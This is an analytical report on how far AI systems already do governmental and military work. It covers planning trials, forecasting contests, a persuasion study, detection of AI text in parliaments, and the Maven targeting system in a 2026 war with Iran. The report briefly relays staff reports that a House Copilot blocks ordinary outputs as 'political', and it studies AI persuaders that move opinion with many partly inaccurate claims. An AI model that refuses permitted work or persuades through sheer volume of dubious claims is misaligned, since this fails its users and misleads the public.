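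The Air Force, which has an interest in the programme's success, scored the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the graders marked, or whether they knew which ones came from software. No one carried out the plans against an enemy who could react, so "viable" means that the graders thought a plan would work.

The 97% is harder to interpret because the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, and Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 concerned weather. People added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan with the wrong sensor for fog might not look like a hallucination. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

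The published speeds also don't quite match. Ohlund said that the tools produced plans in under one minute and that they were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes, and getting below one minute takes a cut of about 95%. If "90% faster" means nearly double the speed, the software would have needed ten minutes. The mismatch is worse because "up to" should describe the largest saving. Perhaps Ohlund used a different baseline for the percentage or counted the time people spent reviewing the output. The tools were clearly much faster, but the figures don't establish by how much.

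### From staff work to command

In May 2026, in a larger trial called MASH, the Air Force combined software tools that worked out the possible actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out, and added supporting forces to make a full course of action. Captain Adam Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. But the team had had a week's practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the software to suit them, so not all of the gain would carry over to a new crew with new problems. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was still under way.

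None of these trials tested a general's own task, which is to choose among the plans. Ohlund compared the software's job to that of a good staff officer, who should "package the options for the general", and described generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. He also said none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use.

The briefing also gave the software the commander's objective. The software did not have to decide whether the target was worth attacking or how many aircrew the Air Force should risk to destroy it.

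### Forecasting

Ministers and generals rely on forecasts when they set budgets or prepare for a possible war. Forecasts are easier to grade than battle plans because graders can eventually check them against what happened, so the graders' loyalties matter much less.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that forecast without human help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time.

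The large variation between questions could still hide a modest difference between the teams. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. An official who picked a forecasting program without checking its record could therefore do much worse than one who asked a professional. But Metaculus chose strong competitors on both sides, which makes its comparison fairer than the one in DASH-3.

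Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In summer 2025 one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A year later, on 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was in first place, about 40 points ahead of the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

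The evidence from ForecastBench is more disputed. This benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in a reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do a lot of both discussion and updating. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in defending superforecasters, since its business depends on them, but the objection is a good one because a ministry would let its forecasters talk to each other and change their minds. The objection has less force against the Metaculus comparison, where the professionals and the bots made their forecasts in the same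 season.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, finds a different weakness. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The price serves as an estimate of the probability, so a forecaster could simply copy it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and Dominus finds that none of them reliably beat the market price after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came close. Parity between superforecasters and AI on these questions may therefore mean only that both did about as well as someone who copied the price. Few of the questions in a minister's submissions come with a market price.

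Ministers mostly need conditional forecasts, which are harder to test. A minister considering raising bus fares wants to know how many people will take the bus if fares go up and how many if they don't. Only one of these forecasts can be checked, because fares will either go up or not. A typical tournament question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, doesn't have this problem, since the forecaster has no say in the outcome. Skill at such questions is probably useful for policy advice, but a tournament can't measure how well a forecaster compares an adopted policy with the one the minister rejected.

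### Persuasion

Elected politicians also have to persuade people, and this is the task where the machine's lead is clearest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

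| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the human experts a good chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of training with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after this training. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

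The AI won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

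Another experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with the AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked participants about the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

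Politicians persuade under different conditions from those Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They often do it face to face, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. They often have to persuade other ministers or backbench MPs, who know the subject and want something in return. A minister who needs a colleague's support can offer to drop a clause or pay for a project, but the colleague has to believe that the minister will keep the promise. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one-sided advocacy, which is closer to campaigning than to negotiating. They also scored persuaders on how far opinion moved, whether or not the proposal was a good one, so a minister who won votes with many partly false claims would score well despite doing badly by most other measures.

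The persuasion results also complicate the second part of the claim, which treats public acceptance as a limit on what machines can do. If AI can change people's views on policy, it might also change their views on whether a machine may hold office. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and the fading of the effects they measured suggests that a single conversation would achieve little. Repeated campaigns might achieve more, particularly if they were funded by parties or companies that stood to gain. Public acceptance would then depend partly on the machines' capability, even if nobody was convinced that machines govern well.

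### What it would mean for machines to do the work

A British minister deciding on a flood scheme might receive a submission that estimates the damage under each plan, summarises 4,000 residents' responses to a public consultation, attaches a draft regulation and recommends one plan. A machine could do some of these tasks well and others badly, and different tasks need different tests.

An official can check the damage estimate, at least if the flood comes, and can check a count of how many residents opposed the scheme by reading a random sample of their letters. For tasks like these, "machines can do the work" means that, on a fair sample of real cases, a machine makes no more errors than competent people do and its errors are no more harmful. The best forecasting programs now do about as well as professionals on tournament questions. However, an average score can hide rare disasters. A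 program that is slightly better than officials in most years could be worse overall if it misses the one great flood.

The summary, the draft regulation and battle plans have no answer sheet, so experts have to judge them. Here the claim means that experts who don't know who wrote a piece of work rate the machine's version at least as highly as a competent official's. The experts also have to agree with one another reasonably well, or the ratings will mostly reflect who did the marking. They would need to record serious errors separately from general quality, because a draft regulation may read better than a government lawyer's and still abolish an exemption by accident, which a clarity score would not reveal. DASH-3 comes nearest to such a test, but there is no published evidence that its graders didn't know who wrote each plan. It also tested battle plans rather than legal drafts or policy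 papers, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to a ministry's work.

A machine's recommendation may depend on a choice between values for which experts have no agreed standard, such as whether to give up a village to save a larger town. Generals face such a choice when they decide how much danger their soldiers should accept to spare civilians. A machine can list the options, predict their consequences and apply a set of priorities consistently. Trials can test how well it does these things, but not whether the priorities are right. Judges could mark the choices without knowing which were a machine's, but the marks would show only how closely the machine's choices matched the judges' values.

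In a crisis simulation, researchers could put a language model in charge of an imaginary country and count how often disputes end in war, but a model that surrendered at once would get a perfect score. To penalise surrender, they would have to decide how much risk of war is acceptable to protect territory or independence, the same decision a head of government faces in a real crisis. They can still find some failures without deciding this, such as when a model attacks because it has misread a message, or contradicts its own stated aims.

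The Air Force may soon face the same difficulty. Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that experiments will increasingly use ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". The article describes a later DASH and gives no accuracy figures. A figure like 97% would mean much less for ambiguous problems unless the Air Force first stated which trade-offs it considered acceptable.

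The rival explanation, that people hold office because machines cannot do the work, is therefore only partly testable. Trials could refute it for forecasting, and in time for drafting and planning. But no trial could show whether a machine chooses between values as well as a minister does. These choices are also hard to separate from the technical work. A program that ranks flood plans by cost per house protected gives no value to protecting a medieval bridge, and a minister who reads only the ranking may not notice.

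## AI use in parliaments, ministries and leaders' offices

Ministers, legislators and their staff already use chatbots, mostly to write, although trials have not settled how well machines do official work. A minister deciding on a flood scheme could have a chatbot polish the letter announcing her choice, summarise what residents said, or recommend a plan. If she signed whatever it recommended, it would in effect be making the decision. Evidence of use is most plentiful for wording, which leaves traces in public documents. It becomes scarcer for analysis, then recommendation, then decision, because a minister's reasons for choosing a plan usually leave no such traces.

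### Detecting AI in parliamentary texts

The most detailed measurement of wording is in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026). In most studies, people do little better than guessing when asked which texts a language model wrote, so the researchers trained two classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), one for English and one for Swedish.

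The study started with 1,400 texts from each country's parliament, written before chatbots were widely available. Google's Gemini summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary. For the British texts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did half of this writing. The procedure imitates a busy politician who gives a chatbot a few key points and asks for a page.

The classifier gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is the number of times the word occurs in AI texts minus the number in human texts, divided by the total. A word that occurs 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at 20/40, or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes, and a text counts as AI-generated if its weights add up to zero or more. Anyone accused of using AI can see which words led to the result. No single word decides it.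 Replacing "United Kingdom", which is more typical of AI texts, with "UK", which is more typical of human ones, lowered an AI-written paragraph's score from about 13.6 to 8.8, still above the threshold of zero.

Suvanto and colleagues then ran the classifiers on 4,209 British texts from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish texts from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They classified each text as a whole and flagged any text with at least one paragraph that looked AI-generated.

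Checking a text paragraph by paragraph gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. In testing, the English version wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs. If errors were independent, a human text of ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of being flagged at least once. The researchers therefore ignored very short paragraphs and those whose scores were close to zero. After that, the classifiers flagged 2.35% of British texts from 2021 and 0.99% of Swedish texts from the 2021–22 session, although people almost certainly wrote all of them. When classifying whole texts from the same period, each classifier made only one mistake.

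### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of British texts flagged for some AI content rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 15% in early 2026. In Sweden it rose from 1.7% to 9.4% over four sessions. ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of the British texts flagged that year must be false positives.

A flagged text is either a correct detection or a false alarm. The observed share is therefore the true share times the detection rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. Rearranging gives:

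true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the whole 3.5% is error and the classifier never misses an AI text, the British share for 2026 is (15.45 − 3.5) / (100 − 3.5), or about 12%.

The paper's own error rates give a slightly higher estimate. Its measured false positive rate for 2021 is 2.35%. Suvanto and colleagues do not state a detection rate, but their other test results imply one. The English classifier had an accuracy of 95%, a false positive rate of 6.2% and an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.94. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 97% of AI-written paragraphs. The same calculation gives about 99% for Swedish. The British share for 2026 is then (15.45 − 2.35) / (97 − 2.35), or about 14%.

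| Texts | Flagged for some AI content | After correction | Flagged as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2021 | 2.4% | 0% (baseline) | 0.1% |
| UK 2022 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| UK 2023 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| UK 2024 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| UK 2025 | 8.1% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| UK 2026, to 29 April | 15.5% | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| Sweden 2021–22 | 1.0% | 0% (baseline) | 0.03% |
| Sweden 2022–23 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
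| Sweden 2023–24 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Sweden 2024–25 | 8.0% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Sweden 2025–26 | 9.4% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The 97% detection rate is the weakest input because it applies to paragraphs written entirely by a model. A chatbot's paragraph is harder to detect after an official has rewritten half of it. When Suvanto and colleagues replaced several words in their AI-written example, its score fell to 2.9. They point out that this is still positive, but they ignored British scores between −5 and 5 when counting paragraphs, so they would have missed this one. If the classifier caught only half of the texts with AI content, the true British share would be about 27%.

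Some of the rise could also come from better detection, because the classifiers were trained on text from recent models and may be worse at recognising what chatbots wrote in 2023. The British figure for 2026 covers only four months and, judging by the published rates, roughly 330 texts, about 50 of them flagged. That gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Still, the flagged share in 2026 was more than six times that of 2021, which error alone seems unlikely to explain.

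Edinburgh Napier University's press release *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports that 243 of around 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content. At a false positive rate of 2.35%, the classifier would have flagged about 100 of the 4,200 texts even if nobody had used AI. Around 40% of the 243 could therefore be false positives, which is a good reason not to accuse a politician because of one flagged paragraph.

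### Who wrote the British texts

The press release and much of the paper call the British texts "motions", which are proposals that members put to the House. But Suvanto and colleagues say they downloaded "written statements" from Hansard, the official record of parliament. Under the standing order reproduced in UK Parliament's *Written statements*, only ministers and the few other members who answer written questions may make these statements. According to UK Parliament's *Written questions, answers and statements*, they normally put "the day-to-day business of Government" on the record. One of the paper's examples, about a whaling conference, is a minister's report that "all UK objectives for this meeting were achieved".

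Civil servants probably draft most of these statements. The Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024) says that departments upload written statements and are responsible for issuing them on time, but not who writes them. *Working with Ministers* (2015), a handbook for civil servants, has chapters on drafting ministers' letters, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. If officials draft all of these, they probably draft ministers' routine announcements too.

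The British figures are therefore mainly evidence about ministries. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reported that AI use by MPs had quadrupled in four years, but the British data provide almost no evidence about MPs outside the government. Edinburgh Napier University also reports no significant differences between political parties, but this means little for Britain because almost all ministers belong to the governing party. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, so comparing the two parties' statements mostly means comparing later years with earlier ones.

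The distinction also affects what the figures imply about authority. A written statement usually announces a decision the government has already made, in words the minister didn't write. If the official who drafts it uses a chatbot, the minister's position barely changes, though the official may not have a good answer if she asks why a sentence from the chatbot is there.

The Swedish texts are parliamentary motions, in which members suggest what the state should do. A member who gives a chatbot two lines and gets back a page may get facts and arguments he had not thought of, so help with wording can become help with analysis. Swedish members also seem to rely on AI for more of each text than British officials do. In the latest Swedish session, the number of motions flagged as a whole was about two thirds of the number flagged for at least one paragraph. The same ratio in Britain in 2026 was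 about one seventh. Suvanto and colleagues warn that results in the two languages may not be comparable, but the gap would fit with British officials using AI to add or polish a passage and Swedish members taking the whole draft from it.

Chalmers University of Technology's Swedish press release, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, puts the number of such motions in the latest session at around 300. Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts from both countries for chatbot names and terms such as "language model", read every match, and found that none of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The guidelines they cite recommend disclosure but do not require it.

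### Speeches

An analysis that The Economist published in September 2026 gives better evidence on what legislators themselves say. According to a Canadian Press report, *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), The Economist ran speeches, comments and questions of more than 100 words from Hansard through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The detector flagged as much as 20% of what Canadian MPs said on the floor of the House in late 2025, the second-highest rate in a comparison that included Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Smith (2026) reports in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that the figure was about a tenth of words in the British House of Commons and higher in the House of Lords.

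That tenth is not directly comparable with the 15% for ministers' statements. The Economist's figure is a share of words, whereas Suvanto and colleagues flag a whole statement if it contains a single suspicious paragraph. If a chatbot wrote one paragraph in twelve, the whole statement would count towards the 15%. Measured by words, AI's share of the statements would be much lower, and possibly lower than its share of the speeches. The 100-word minimum also excludes the quick exchanges that members are least likely to have scripted, so AI's share of everything said in the chamber is probably somewhat below a tenth.

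Smith, a journalist who covers the Canadian parliament, thinks the Canadian figure looks high. AI detectors are not always accurate, and MPs recite talking points from their leaders' offices, which might sound AI-generated even when a person wrote them. A smaller study suggests that false positives can't explain most of the result. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran Pangram on 600 extracts from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Half came from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, matched by length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the 300 older extracts and 43 of the 300 newer ones.

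Pangram flagged none of 300 extracts from Welsh politicians' speeches before 2022, which presumably also contained recited talking points. Its false positive rate on speeches like these is therefore probably below 1%. Even a 1% rate would lower Allen's estimate only from 14.3% to about 13%. However, a test on old speeches can't rule out that people who read a lot of AI text have begun to write like it.

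In Allen's newer extracts, the flagged share was 1% in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's Welsh election. Each period seems to have had only about 100 extracts, so the last two figures are rough, but the rise from 1% is too large to be chance. Some of the flagged extracts were ministers' prepared replies, so in Wales, as in London, AI text also reaches parliament through the government.

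Counting phrases is a cruder measure. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that ChatGPT often opens parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome found the phrase 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same part of 2023. This fits the detectors' results, though MPs also copy each other.

None of these methods can identify who used the chatbot. Smith points out that Canadian backbenchers sometimes read out speeches civil servants have written on government bills. If an official drafted such a speech with AI, a detector would attribute the AI use to the MP, who might not know about it. In that case the more serious problem, which predates AI, is that an MP who is supposed to scrutinise the government is reading out its script.

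Some members say they use AI for more than wording. Luc Berthold, a Conservative MP, told the Canadian Press that he uses it mainly for research but will keep a sentence "if the sentence is really good". His colleague Scott Reid was asking a question in the House when a member opposite heckled so loudly that he could barely think. Reid asked an AI which standing order the heckler was breaking so that he could report it to the clerk. This was a minor use of AI for legal analysis, and Hansard would not show it.

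### Bills, regulations and official assistants

AI has already drafted at least one law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. He said he had kept quiet because he feared that the council would otherwise reject it. People still made the decision, since Rosário chose the problem and the remedy and the councillors voted on the text, but the councillors voted without knowing that AI had written it.

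Regulations are a more important test, because there are far more of them than laws and few people outside the affected industries read them. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini. Such a plan does not establish how much of an AI draft remains after review. Measuring that would require comparing the first draft with the published rule, and departments rarely release first drafts.

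The British House of Commons uses AI for a more modest task, helping staff check whether MPs' written questions to ministers repeat earlier ones. MPs submit large numbers of these questions, and the rules restrict those that a minister has already answered. In May 2026 the Table Office, which processes the questions, added an AI feature that lists earlier questions with at least 80% similarity, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). Staff then judge whether the rule applies, because two questions about waiting times could differ only in the name of the hospital.

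In August the Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake asked what assessment the House of Commons Commission had made of the tool's accuracy. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), was that the Table Office finds it helpful, that staff also use older search tools, and that staff remain responsible for the decision. The roles are clearly divided, with the tool finding material and a person deciding, but the answer gave no error rate, so nobody outside the office can tell how often the tool misses a duplicate or how often staff disagree with it.

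Figures for general-purpose assistants are larger and less informative. In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft's Copilot, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation of its own trial, the Department for Business and Trade did not find good evidence that such savings made staff more productive. Neither result shows how the assistant affected the advice ministers received. User counts also do not distinguish an official who uses Copilot to tidy up the minutes of a meeting from one who asks it which flood plan to recommend.

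User numbers based on official licences also miss people who use a chatbot without approval or outside the official system. In a comment on Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a reader from the organisation POPVOX passes on reports from congressional staff that the Copilot provided to the US House of Representatives sometimes blocks outputs as "political". If these secondhand reports are accurate, staff who want help with a speech have a reason to use another chatbot.

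Letters from the public may be where AI has the most influence on what politicians know. Reader told PoliticsHome that he gets more than 500 emails a week, from campaign petitions to complicated legal queries, and considers AI necessary to deal with them. Davey (2026) argues in *The Slop Gap* that AI has caused part of the problem by letting people write to their MP with less time, effort and knowledge of how government works. An MP's office might then use a chatbot to read emails that constituents wrote with one.

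When an MP's office uses AI to draft a polite reply to a constituent, the software is only helping with wording. If it also sorts the letters and reports what constituents are worried about, it is doing analysis, and the MP may never see the letters it missorted. A human assistant could make the same mistakes. There is plenty of testimony that MPs' offices draft replies with AI, but much less evidence about how many use it to summarise public opinion.

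### Leaders who consult chatbots

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. VnExpress' *AI in government?* quotes the questions he had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, and said other cabinet members used AI in their daily work. After this raised concerns, a spokesperson stressed that Kristersson was careful and did not share security-sensitive information.

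Asking a chatbot what other countries have done is a request for research that a prime minister would otherwise give to an official, while asking whether to think the complete opposite is closer to seeking a recommendation. The second question could be a good habit, since advisers may hesitate to tell a prime minister that the whole plan is wrong. The spokesperson's answer addressed secrecy, but a chatbot could change Kristersson's mind even if he told it no secrets. His public statements don't establish whether that ever happened.

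A South Korean case concerns the public use of a chatbot's answer. *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) reproduces the AI researcher Joanna Bryson's full October 2026 interview with a reporter from the news outlet AJP, for a story with the same headline. The reporter asked whether researching a legal question with a chatbot differs in principle from "publicly displaying its answer to lend authority to a political argument", and mentioned constitutional interpretation in another question. The questions imply that the president had displayed such an answer, but not that the chatbot had shaped the president's view. Politicians can ask a chatbot to support a position they already hold, just as they can quote an expert who agrees with them.

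Bryson replied that people should always disclose where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. This is difficult with a chatbot, even one that names its sources, because its answer may not be based on them. Bryson advises looking up the sources anyway and, for hard problems, asking several independent models, preferably from different countries. This would help leaders who want to be right, but would do little to stop others from asking until a model agrees with them.

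The reporter also asked how anyone could tell whether a president remained in control or was "simply endorsing a machine-generated conclusion". Bryson saw no simple way to monitor this and relied instead on institutions that hold powerful people to account. Monitoring is difficult because a president who agrees with a chatbot's recommendation after weighing it carefully leaves the same public record as one who signs it unread.

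An office could keep better records by writing down the leader's view before consulting the AI system, saving the system's answer, and noting what changed. Over a few hundred decisions, these records would show how often the leader moved towards the system's recommendation and how often the leader rejected it. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a good adviser should change people's minds fairly often.

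Public pressure currently gives politicians a reason to record less of their AI use. Davey recounts that in November 2026 a photographer caught a special adviser using ChatGPT to edit a speech, and the British prime minister's office had to issue a statement. If editing a speech with AI is embarrassing enough to require a statement, a minister who asked a chatbot which flood plan to choose is unlikely to disclose it.

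## AI use in military staffs and operations

There is little evidence of ministers acting on AI recommendations, but the US military openly uses software that recommends what to attack and with which weapon. The data company Palantir built the software, called the Maven Smart System, for the Pentagon. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) explains that it grew out of Project Maven, a narrow experiment begun in 2017 to help analysts review drone footage. By September 2026, all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, used Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was also finding uses for it in logistics, readiness and budgeting.

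### From drone footage to a strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. A computer-vision model recognises the launcher and puts a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. The analyst can therefore compare the video with radar or signals intelligence on a single map. This check matters because the models make mistakes. Air Force Times cites a 2024 report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy figure.

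Maven then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the launcher, and staff can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review the strike before the commander makes the final decision. The Army's targeting manual gives the commander final authority over the target and the acceptable risk. After the commander decides, an operator can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects.

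Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needs four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks is weak evidence of how carefully anyone thought between them. Time would be better evidence, but the published figures leave out the commander's own review. Two of the times below come from *Written Statement for the Record*, which Stanley (2026) gave to Congress as the Pentagon's AI chief. Another comes from people involved in a Pentagon inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The figure for air missions is from *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for a Georgetown University research centre.

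| Work | Before | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Targeting timelines" | Days | Seconds | Stanley |
| Synchronising targeting across Central Command's region | Weeks | Hours | Stanley |
| Work on the list of proposed targets | Hours | Minutes | EconoTimes |
| Planning the day's air missions | 72 hours | Still 72 hours | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| The commander's review | Not published | Not published | |

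"Seconds" probably describes how quickly the software turns data into a recommendation. It can't describe the whole path to a planned air strike if the aircraft and crews still take three days to arrange. Staff could spend some of those three days checking the target, but they don't have that time if the target is a launcher that may drive away.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By the Pentagon's count, the American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that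 Maven can also search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war.

At one point Maven's daily use reached about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 15 billion words. If Maven's 50,000 users had divided them equally, each would have had to read for about 20 hours that day. The models may have processed some of the same text many times, but people can't have checked more than a small part of it.

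The language model's contribution is less clear. CSIS reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, powered Maven's language functions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. This fits the CSIS account, in which computer vision finds objects while language models answer questions, look for patterns in the detections and help develop courses of action.

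Claude may therefore have sorted and written up targets that people or other software had found. Even sorting could affect decisions, because a ranking influences which targets a busy commander looks at first. The legal drafts could matter more, because a lawyer in a hurry will find it harder to spot the flaws in a finished justification than to notice them while trying to write one.

CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Staffing may have changed more. In exercises, one Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Tech Brew suggests that AI brought a similar reduction in staff in Iran, but the exercises do not establish how many people checked targets there.

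The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about who should set limits on the model's use. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. A supplier's terms had been one barrier to letting software make lethal decisions, and the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only barrier. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

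### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other counts range from 156 to at least 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The school building in Minab had once belonged to the military base next door. According to Just Security, a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and it had gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. Publicly available satellite images showed that it was in civilian use. But The New York Times, citing the military's preliminary findings, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as part of the base, and that Central Command officers used those records to create the strike coordinates.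 An analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

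None of these failures required AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have selected the Minab base in advance. Bloomberg's sources describe a larger role for the software, saying that Maven included the wrongly labelled site in its recommendations for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much.

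Both accounts could be right, in which case the error began in the records and Maven passed it on. It is unclear whether staff would have caught it without Maven. They might not have, since NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, long before any such system existed. But when work on a target list shrinks from hours to minutes, staff have less time to look at a recent photograph. Civilian-harm specialists might also have caught the error, but they never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. AI's most likely contribution was to spread a bad record faster and make it look more trustworthy, though this conclusion depends heavily on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

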